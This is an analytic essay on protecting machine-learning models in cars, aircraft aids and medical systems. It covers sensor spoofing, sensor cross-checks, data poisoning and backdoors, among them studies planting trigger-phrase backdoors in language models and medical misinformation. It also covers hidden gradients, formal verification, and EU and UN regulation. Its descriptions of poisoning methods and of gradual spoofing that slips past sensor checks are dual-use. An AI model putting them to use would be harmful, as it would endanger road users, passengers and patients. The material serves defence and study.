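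Restricting access to the model is a real obstacle to some attacks. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made barely visible changes to camera images and caused a safety violation in 87% of daytime tests on SimLingo. The attack required the gradients of the part of the model that processes images, as well as the ability to change the pixels directly. Each altered image took almost seven seconds to compute, so an attacker would have to prepare the images beforehand, because a car takes in several a second. Hiding the weights and protecting the link between camera and computer both make this attack harder. However, SimLingo's image network comes from a public model, so an attacker could download a closely related network.

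Locking a sensor's housing does not keep out light, sound or radio waves. A camera has to admit light from the road, and a lidar has to accept laser pulses that return from outside. An attacker with a laser or loudspeaker can therefore change what a sensor reports from a public place, without touching the vehicle. This is why such interference falls between the two columns of Valentin's table, changes to the world and changes to the sensor.

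For these attacks, restricting access has to mean either keeping people at a distance or making the sensor harder to fool. An airport can keep most people away from a taxiing aircraft, although someone outside the fence could still aim a laser at it. Carmakers don't have that control over who gets near their cars on public roads.

Makers can do more to protect the sensors themselves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe lidars that vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature, so that an attacker's pulses don't match. A pulse signature works like a cryptographic key, unlike a set of weights, because the sensor can choose a new random pattern for every pulse. Researchers have already found ways to attack these newer lidars too. Damping and shielding protect motion sensors, and some drones carry several that respond to different pitches, so that one sound can't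 disturb them all.

None of this stops someone from changing the scene. A camera that works perfectly will still record a fake stop sign or a screen on the vehicle ahead. A mirror can deceive even a lidar that rejects every outside pulse, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own beams.

### Comparing one sensor with another

A vehicle can also check its sensors against each other. If its lidar indicates that it has jumped 4 m sideways but its motion sensors record no such movement, one of them is wrong. Nagata and colleagues used this comparison to build a defence that needs only the motion signals such vehicles normally have. It accurately detected false lidar returns, including those from their own new attack, and greatly limited the resulting position error.

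An attacker can respond by shifting the position estimate slowly. Suppose a landing or taxiing aid estimates sideways position from 30 images a second. A shift of 3 m between two images would mean a sideways speed of 90 m/s, which is impossible. If the attacker instead shifts the estimate by 1 cm per image, it reaches 3 m in ten seconds at a believable 0.3 m/s. Over the same ten seconds, a motion sensor that misreads acceleration by 0.05 m/s² will put the position off by ½ × 0.05 × 10², or 2.5 m. Comparing the two estimates could then barely distinguish the attack from the sensor's own drift. Attackers who forge satellite positioning signals already work like this, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, starting with small errors that grow over time. A better motion sensor, or a third source such as wheel speed, reduces how far an attacker can shift the estimate without being detected.

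Unlike secrecy, comparing sensors still helps when the attacker knows every weight, because the attacker has to deceive two different physical instruments in the same way at the same time. If an attacker removes an object from the lidar's data, for example, it may still be visible to the camera.

Researchers rarely test their attacks against systems that combine several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested this way, so many published success rates may be too high for vehicles with such systems. The four production cars may not benefit from combined sensors, however. Wang and colleagues searched the manuals and websites of 13 brands with sign recognition. For 12 of them, including all the brands they tested, they found no evidence that the cars used anything but the camera to read signs.

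Combining sensors does not guarantee safety either. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a physical object shaped to deceive camera and lidar together, and a lidar attack designed to make the false data outweigh the camera's. Another attacker forged satellite signals only when the vehicle was relying on them most. Such attackers benefit from knowing how the vehicle weighs its sensors, so keeping that secret may help somewhat. Transfuser combines camera and lidar, but Sahu and colleagues made it crash by blurring the camera images alone. A model that has learned to rely on its camera may keep doing so when the image is useless, unless its maker adds an explicit check.

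Sahu and colleagues built one such check, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views, and between each image and the one before. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking a fraction of a millisecond for each. The perfect score is less impressive because the detector had trained on the same three disturbances in the same simulator, and the attackers did nothing to avoid it. When the researchers tried to recognise disturbed images without training on them, blurred images stood out somewhat, but those with stripes or ghost objects were mixed in with normal ones.

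The vehicle also needs something safe to do after an alarm. A car can slow down and stop, but a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous, and an attacker with a loudspeaker could cause one. A landing aircraft cannot stop, but its crew can ignore the camera and use other instruments, or abandon the landing and try again, provided that the aid warns them early enough and they have not come to depend on it.

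## Controlling who can change the training data and the model

The attacks described so far leave the model as its maker built it. An attacker who can change the training data or the weights can build the failure into the model instead. Valentin's sixth assumption is that only trusted people can make such changes. Secrecy does little to ensure this, because it restricts only reading. Integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed a file without permission, is a separate property, and a dataset can have either one without the other:

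| | Outsiders can change it | Outsiders can't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can read it | Wikipedia | A published dataset with checksums |
| Outsiders can't read it | A private dataset collected from public websites | A maker's own recordings under strict access control |

A checksum, or hash, is a short number that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. If a publisher lists the hash of every image, anyone who downloads the dataset can check that the images are the originals. A private dataset collected from the web lacks this protection unless its owner adds it.

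### How a backdoor works

OWASP distinguishes two aims of poisoning. Sabotage makes a model fail on ordinary inputs, so normal tests have a good chance of revealing it. A backdoor makes the model fail only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In OWASP's example, an attacker makes an autonomous missile's camera system classify houses as fighter planes. A good test set would include houses and expose the problem. If the trigger is a white cross on the door, tests would probably miss the backdoor because the test set is unlikely to include houses with that mark.

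The linear runway model shows why a backdoor may need few examples. Let t be 1 if a yellow square is visible beside the runway and 0 if it isn't, and give it its own weight v:

estimated offset = w·x + b + v·t.

Training changes v in proportion to the model's error multiplied by t. On a clean image t is 0, so v stays where it is, however many clean images the maker has. Now suppose an attacker adds images that contain the square and have labels 5 m off. If each one closes 2% of the remaining gap, then after n poisoned images

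v = 5 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) metres.

After 100 poisoned images, v is about 4.3 m, and after 250 it is almost 5 m. These values are the same whether there are ten thousand clean images or ten million. The model then works normally unless there is a yellow square beside the runway.

Sabotage requires a larger share of the training data than a backdoor does, because it changes weights that clean images also use, and training on those images pulls the weights back. A backdoor in a deep network falls somewhere between these two cases, because the network's response to a trigger shares some weights with its ordinary behaviour.

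### How little an attacker needs

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

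The researchers tested the attack on their own computers and never served a poisoned image to anyone. They replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, left the captions unchanged and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified an image of their choice 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

The attacker has to know which addresses the dataset uses, so a maker gets some protection by keeping its list of sources private, unless the list includes a public dataset.

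The success of a poisoning attack may depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

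OWASP recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but model makers have a reason not to rely on this against backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further for a particular purpose), raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference to the attack.

Their backdoors were simple, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that companies carry out before release. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The figure of 250 comes from experiments on text models, so a camera model might need more or fewer poisoned examples.

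In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine), Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims that needed no trigger. They replaced 0.001% of the text in The Pile, a popular training collection, with misinformation written by another AI model. For vaccines, they found that about 2,000 false articles increased harmful output by 4.8%, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning.

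The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion weights, according to the study's supplement. It also sorts The Pile's 22 sources by how easily a stranger could add unchecked text and counts seven as vulnerable, including a large copy of the open web.

TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate, would do the same to a model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The estimate assumes that the share of false text stays constant. As with sabotage of the linear model, that share probably matters more here than it does for a backdoor, because the model also learns from many true claims about vaccines. Far fewer articles may therefore not be enough, though the results of Souly and colleagues might suggest they would be.

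Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't depend on finding the false articles. A program compares the medical statements in a model's output with a database of known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so about one warning in five was a false alarm.

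### A rider who disappears

Two studies from 2026 planted backdoors in driving models. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source system in which one model predicts the next few camera images and another plans the car's path from those predictions. They fine-tuned the first model on short clips. In 5% of the clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet to the first four images but not the next four, so the rider seemed to vanish.

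When such a rider appeared in tests, the poisoned model predicted a road without the rider 92.5% of the time. In 86.2% of cases the planner also kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 12.5% without poisoning. With half as many poisoned clips, the figure was 70%. The planner's own training data were clean, and neither model did worse on ordinary scenes.

Cyclists who did not match the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. A rider in blue caused the same failure 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4%, so a maker that tested many kinds of cyclist might notice something was wrong. Shuai and colleagues tested one system and one trigger, and measured planned paths rather than collisions.

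Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, poisoned between 2.5% and 10% of the fine-tuning data for two sizes of a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall with an instruction in another language, such as Chinese. The attack succeeded 87% of the time on average for the smaller model and 90% for the larger, with almost no false triggers. On clean inputs, the poisoned models scored better than the originals on most measures. This backdoor is harder to use on a road than one triggered by a rider in a yellow helmet, because an attacker would need to influence both the scene and the instruction.

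### What each control stops

**Write permissions** let each person change only the files their work requires. OWASP recommends separate storage areas for data from outside, data being prepared and data used for training. An engineer who trains the model might be able to read the images but not edit them, so an intruder who steals that engineer's password can't alter them either. Permissions don't protect against images that were poisoned before they arrived.

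**Checksums and signatures** reveal later changes to the training images. The maker computes a hash for each image on arrival and checks it again before training. An intruder might replace both the image and its hash, so the maker also signs the list of hashes with a private key stored elsewhere. The check can be too strict for images that others host, because websites often resize or recompress pictures for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues found that only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online five years after one download of a public dataset matched their original hashes. A maker that keeps its own copy avoids this problem, but no hash can show that an image was sound when the maker first received it.

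**Records of origin** show where each image came from, who labelled it and which models used it. They limit the damage from poisoning but don't prevent it. A maker that finds one poisoned image can remove everything else from the same source and work out which models to retrain. This depends on people and suppliers filling in the records accurately.

**Separation of duties** means that no one person can complete a sensitive step alone. The employee who supplies images doesn't approve them, and the engineer who trains a model doesn't release it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get tampered data or a tampered model into use.

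**Signed updates** protect the model on its way to the product. The maker signs the finished model, and each car or device checks the signature before installing it. An attacker who takes over the download server still can't get the fleet to install an altered model without the signing key. The voltage faults used on Tesla's computer can defeat a signature check, but only on a computer that the attacker has opened. Signing protects a fleet's integrity much better than encryption protects its secrecy, because altering the weights in one car affects only that car, while copying them exposes the whole fleet. However, signing doesn't help if the maker has unknowingly trained a poisoned model, because the signature will still be valid.

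### Recordings from customers' cars

A carmaker that trains on recordings from its customers' cars accepts data from people it has no reason to trust. The car can sign each recording, which shows where it came from and that nobody changed it on the way. But the owner can stage what the camera records. The owner may also be able to extract the signing key, like the identity key in Tesla's computer, and use it to sign edited video.

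Having trusted staff label the recordings helps with some models, but not with one like the model Shuai and colleagues attacked, which learns to predict what the camera will record next. The correct answer for such a model is the rest of the clip, so anyone who supplies a clip also supplies its label.

The maker can limit how many clips it takes from any one car. If a backdoor needed 250 clips and the maker took at most five from each car, the attacker would need 50 cars, or the keys from 50 cars. The maker could also prefer scenes that several unrelated cars had recorded. But carmakers want customers' recordings largely for rare events missing from their own test drives, and other cars will seldom have recorded the same event.

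### A model from a supplier

A valid signature on a pretrained model shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not what went into its training. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how a single compromised image encoder (the part of a model that turns images into features) can pass its backdoor to every system built on it.

A buyer can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can activate a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder, so a buyer who tests the model only before fine-tuning could miss it.

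OWASP suggests running several models in separately protected environments and ignoring any model whose output deviates from the others. This works only if the models weren't derived from the same compromised model, and it needs more computing power than many products have. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, propose a similar check for hospitals, which would compare models from different suppliers, or a new version of a model with older ones. They say that nobody has validated this check. They estimate that one poisoned medical model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

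### A trusted insider

Abtahi and colleagues are most concerned about attacks by hospital employees, such as radiology technicians, who contribute data as part of their ordinary work. In one of their hypothetical cases, an employee adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients.

Most of the controls do little against an employee who has permission to add images and adds poisoned ones. Checksums will not flag these images, because they only detect changes made after an image is added. The records of origin will identify the employee, but only after someone becomes suspicious. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

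Checking images by hand helps if the sample is large enough. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 of the million images, chosen at random, has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned images. With 10,000 images, the chance is 92%. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned image, which is hard if the trigger looks like ordinary graffiti. Having a second person label each image without seeing the first label would catch false labels, but not a hidden object in a correctly labelled image.

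Secrecy can make an attack harder to carry out, but also harder to detect. A small, closed team has fewer potential malicious insiders, but also fewer people who might notice something odd. OWASP lists a technique that hides the training data and weights even from the engineers who work with them. It would make theft harder, but it would also stop those engineers from checking the images for tampering. Abtahi and colleagues see a similar problem with privacy law, which can prevent hospitals from comparing records across patients and institutions to find a pattern of poisoning.

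### Inspecting a model that its supplier keeps secret

The conflict is sharpest for a buyer who can only query the model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and nobody can try every possible one. Two established methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, run the training images through the model and record the activity of its internal units. Poisoned images often differ in this activity from others with the same label, because the model classified them by the trigger rather than the object. Both methods need the weights and the training data, which Valentin would have suppliers withhold. Even hospitals with full access would have trouble, since *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that ready-made tools for their security teams are scarce.

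A supplier can reply that the buyer doesn't have to do the inspection. An independent laboratory could do it under a confidentiality agreement:

1. The supplier lets the laboratory examine the weights, training data and records of origin, on the supplier's own premises if necessary.
2. The laboratory searches for backdoors and checks the sources of the data.
3. If it is satisfied, it signs the hash of the model.
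4. The buyer, or the product itself, checks that the installed model has the same hash.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. The supplier could also publish a hash of its secret dataset before training begins, which would stop it from showing the laboratory a cleaner version later. It could leave a copy of everything in escrow, with a third party that releases it only in agreed circumstances. After a crash, investigators could then examine the same model that was in the car.

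This arrangement would remove most of the conflict between secrecy and inspection, but the buyer would depend on how well the laboratory searched for backdoors, and no known method finds all of them. The laboratory would also struggle to confirm that the weights came from the data it saw, because retraining a large model is expensive and the new weights would not match the old ones. Each update would need another inspection. The copy in escrow would give thieves another target, although it is far easier to guard than the copies inside products that anyone can buy.

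## Testing and certifying a system whose model is secret

A manufacturer that keeps its model secret still has to show that the product is safe. Restricted access can support a claim about attackers who lack the weights, but not a claim that the model itself is robust. These claims are easy to confuse because an attack made without the weights may miss a weakness in the model.

### What a maker may claim

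In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask designers of defences to make specific, testable claims. Their example is a model that stays 90% accurate when an attacker with full access changes each pixel value by up to 0.031. They accept that a designer may keep the weights secret, but they think a convincing claim should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also reject claims that depend on limiting the attacker's computing time, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

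The maker of a hardened model like RobustBlack's Swin-L should give a regulator the success rates of both transfer attacks (9%) and white-box attacks (about 26%). Reporting only the transfer rate would mislead the regulator. The maker should also state that this rate holds only while the weights stay secret and nobody finds a better surrogate model.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

In the linear runway model, an attacker who changes every pixel value by one brightness level can move the estimate by 5.9 m. Suppose the maker adds a step that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, leaving 16 brightness levels instead of 256. The rounding almost always removes a very small change to the image, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. A tester who can only send queries and raises one pixel value by one level sees no change in 16 cases out of 17.

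The weakness is still there. If an attacker moves every pixel value by one level in the harmful direction, about one in 17 crosses a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 17 levels. On average, the estimate moves by

(1/17) × 17 × 5.9 m = 5.9 m,

exactly as far as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it and choose the directions from the weights.

Athalye and colleagues found this problem in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness against attackers with the weights. The seven hid the gradient in different ways. Some contained steps like rounding, some changed the image or the network at random, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful. The researchers defeated six completely and one partly,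 within the limits the designers had set. They replaced steps that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and averaged over many random draws when the defence was random.

One of the seven converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, and added adversarial training. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their own attack, which used the weights. Transfer attacks, which are computed on another model, cut this to 67%. That should have been a warning, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Athalye and colleagues used a better approximation of the gradient to reduce the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the thermometer step and the 67% that a tester limited to transfer attacks would have reported.

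Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined models that read marks on ballot papers. Some trained models were so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the computer's limited numerical precision turned the gradient into zero. These models looked robust until the researchers changed the error measure used in the attack.

### How testers look for hidden gradients today

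Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attack without the weights does better than one with them;
- an attack allowed to change the image without limit still sometimes fails;
- random search finds failures that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Most of these comparisons require a gradient attack, which a tester without the weights can only approximate.

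Researchers now often report such checks when they propose a defence. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with slopes measured directly. For an image x and a random direction v, it measures how the error L changes over a small distance η each way:

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η.

This should match the slope that the gradient predicts along v. Across ten directions per image and three values of η, the two slopes typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. *DRIFT* also reports that the gradient had a median length of 1.67. The length matters because in the rounding example both slopes would usually be zero, so they would agree without revealing the weakness.

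Black-box attacks are still useful in such tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild an image before a model classifies it. One held up well against attacks that used its own gradient, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks adapted to it. Another, which rebuilt more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the adapted attacks.

Transfer attacks can also miss a serious weakness. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), they had almost no effect on an object detector, while white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, disrupted it badly. A maker that ran only transfer attacks would have found almost nothing wrong. The white-box attacks' greater success is evidence against gradient masking. The paper does not test query attacks or the full AutoAttack set, so even its white-box results may understate the weakness.

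*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that no single procedure yet detects hidden gradients in every kind of model. It also describes a test of 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst attack, even where their average results had improved. A regulator that accepts an average over many attacks could therefore certify a model that a single attack defeats every time.

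### Testing with the weights inside the company

A maker can test its own model with white-box attacks, which use the weights, while keeping the weights secret from everyone else. These attacks find weaknesses faster than querying the product does, and the results still apply if the weights leak. Valentin would leave empirical robustness out of certification because nobody knows what level to demand, but a regulator could require the maker to report its white-box results without setting a pass mark.

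The history of failed defences is the main reason to doubt that internal testing is enough. The designers of the seven defences had the weights too, and they still overestimated how well their defences worked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. This analysis often came from outsiders, who could study the defences because the designers had described them and sometimes released the code. A maker that keeps everything secret loses those critics and has to replace them. It can give the weights to a team that didn't build the model, or hire outside specialists and pay them for every weakness they find.

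AI can now do part of this testing. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could defeat 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent in early 2025 defeated 21% of them. Models have become much better since then, so a maker can afford to attack every new version of its product automatically, and an attacker with leaked weights can use the same tools.

### Can a proof replace the attacks?

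A system that resists every attack tried in testing might still fail against the next one. Formal verification aims to rule this out by proving that no change to the input within a stated limit produces an unacceptable output. A verifier starts with every image within ε of a given one, works out layer by layer the range of each value the network computes, and checks the range of the final output.

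For the linear runway model this is easy and exact, because 5.9 m is the largest possible shift. To prove that the output never shifts by more than Boeing's 1.5 m, the maker would have to reduce the sum of |w| to about a quarter. In a deep network, fast methods overestimate the range at each layer, so they may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods exist for piecewise linear networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

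Valentin doubts that such proofs belong in certification, because each one covers so little. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value can lie anywhere in an interval 0.2 wide. With d pixel values, the proof around one image covers

0.2 × 0.2 × … × 0.2 = 0.2ᵈ

of all possible images. This is 4% for two pixel values and about a ten-millionth for ten. For the 150,528 pixel values of the landing model, it is a decimal point followed by more than 105,000 zeros.

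But Valentin points out in a footnote that realistic images also occupy a vanishingly small part of that space, so a proof may cover a share of them much larger than 0.2ᵈ. Valentin knew of no study that had measured that share.

A proof may cover only a small share of realistic images, even though the counterargument is right that nearly all the images counted in 0.2ᵈ are random speckle that no camera would record. If runway images varied in only ten ways, such as offset, yaw and the height of the sun, and each proof covered a fifth of the range of each, the maker would need almost ten million proofs. A real proof would cover less than a fifth, because a small sideways movement shifts the white lines in the picture and changes the pixels along their edges by far more than 0.1.

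Valentin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a limit on how much each pixel can change describes neither natural disturbances nor most real attacks. For example, a false marking painted on the runway changes a few hundred pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged, so the proof doesn't cover it. Researchers have proved robustness to rotation and some other realistic changes, but Valentin found these methods severely limited.

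Valentin judged the state of the art by a 2021 competition in which twelve teams' programs had up to five minutes for each case. In each of the nine sets of problems, at least one program settled every case. But one of the image networks was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the networks engineers normally use, and its input images were only 32×32 pixels, with changes of one brightness level.

Verifiers have become faster and can handle larger networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. But a proof still covers only the inputs and changes that someone has specified. Proofs are most useful for small networks with few inputs, or for a short list of changes that the maker can describe exactly. They also require the weights, so an outsider with only query access can't check them.

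### What secrecy costs investigators and auditors

After a crash, investigators need to know what the system's sensors recorded and how the model responded. The Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, by the Berlin group that broke into Tesla's Autopilot computer, notes that the protection hiding the Autopilot models from competitors also makes it harder for third parties to get those recordings.

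In a US court case, Tesla said it could not find data about a crash, and the plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, the hacker found the key data, marked for deletion, in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. The hacker also found confirmation that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes this account from the *Washington Post*.

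A maker could, however, release the recordings of a crash without revealing the model, because recordings and weights are separate files. Investigators need the model only to find out why it misread the camera images. With a working copy, they can replay the images, remove one object or shadow at a time, and see which change corrects the output. The copy has to include the software that runs the model. When Carlini and colleagues tried to run the published code for 211 papers on defences, they succeeded with only 46, mostly because the software was out of date or the instructions were incomplete. An investigator who receives only a file of weights ten years after a product went on sale might have the same trouble.

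Auditors who can only query a model learn less about its resistance to attacks than about its ordinary reliability. If an auditor tries 100,000 random changes to an image and none causes a failure, the failure rate for random changes is very probably below 0.003%. But the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so no feasible number of random tests would reveal the failures that deliberately chosen changes of the same size can cause.

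Makers have serious reasons for refusing wider access. A competitor with the weights could copy a product that took years of data collection. An attacker could use the weights to compute attacks directly. Camera recordings also show passers-by who never agreed to appear in them. These are good reasons not to publish, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential inspection on the maker's own premises, like the one suggested for finding backdoors.

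Poretschkin and colleagues treat robustness and auditability as separate areas of risk in their catalogue. The distinction is useful here because a secret model may be robust even if no one outside the company can confirm it.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's cybersecurity rule, which covers most of the attacks discussed so far. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and these measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A maker could cite restricted access as one such measure, but the system itself must be resilient, and a secret model that fails easily under attack would not obviously meet that requirement.

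These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a design before the relevant date can generally keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. The Commission may limit the requirements for products covered by sector-specific laws that protect people equally well.

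Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars and aircraft, and Article 15 is not one of them. When the EU writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

UN Regulation 155 is the main text for cars. It requires a carmaker to run a system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test its protective measures before approval. Vehicles must also be able to provide data for analysing attacks. The regulation has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Its original list of threats includes the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle but doesn't name adversarial examples.

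The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of connected medical devices to submit threat models and the results of security tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance lists poisoning, model theft and model evasion among the threats to devices that use AI.

Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, the authorities that supervise products on the market get full access to a secret model's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

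The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out similar powers for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. A notified body can examine the data, demand further tests from the maker and run its own if it isn't satisfied. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed, and trade secret law still applies.

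That order makes sense for protecting trade secrets but works poorly for adversarial testing. An assessor who starts without the weights may find no weakness and so have no grounds for requesting them. The assessor can instead use the power to demand further tests, asking the maker to attack the model on the maker's own premises, using the weights, and report the results. Neither Article 15 nor Regulation 155 explicitly requires this kind of test.

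### A safety argument for the runway model

Suppose the maker of the runway model wants to show that no attacker can steer the aircraft off the runway. An argument based on restricted access uses all six assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | If the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can read out the weights | Specialists try to extract them from a finished unit, with voltage faults and signal measurements | False |
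| 2. Attacks without the weights fail | Transfer attacks from many surrogates, including hardened ones, compared with white-box attacks | No longer relevant |
| 3. Nobody can build a good surrogate without the data | Attacks from surrogates trained on simulated runways and other airports' images | No longer relevant |
| 4. The maker can deny, limit or notice queries | A record of every unit, including spares and scrapped ones | No longer relevant, since the attacker can query a copy |
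| 5. The sensors are out of reach and changing the scene achieves little | Checks on physical access; trials with false markings, lights and screens | Must still hold, against scenes designed with the weights |
| 6. Only trusted people can change the data or the model | Signed files, records of origin and a search for backdoors | Must still hold |

The fifth assumption is the weakest of those that remain, because other people can alter the scene the camera films. The maker therefore needs a way to limit the harm from a wrong estimate. Suppose the aircraft also has a satellite receiver that gives its sideways position to within 1 m. If the model's estimate differs from the receiver's by more than 3 m, the controller switches off and alerts the crew. An attacker who knows every weight can then push the model's estimate at most 4 m from the truth without setting off the alarm.

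The controller steers until the model's estimate of the offset is zero, so an attacker who holds the error at 4 m leaves the aircraft 4 m off the centreline. If its main wheels are 4 m either side of its middle, the outer wheels run 8 m from the centreline. That is 14.5 m inside the edge of a runway 45 m wide, but half a metre beyond the edge of a taxiway 15 m wide. The check therefore supports the argument on the runway but not on the taxiway, where the maker would need a more accurate receiver and a tighter limit.

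This version of the argument holds only if the attacker cannot forge the satellite signal at the same time or alter the software that compares the estimates. The crew must also be able to take over quickly and steer without the aid, because an attacker could set off the alarm on purpose. But a regulator can test the central claim without seeing the weights or finding any adversarial examples. The test is to feed the controller estimates that are wrong by up to 4 m, in the most harmful order, and measure in a simulator how far the aircraft strays.
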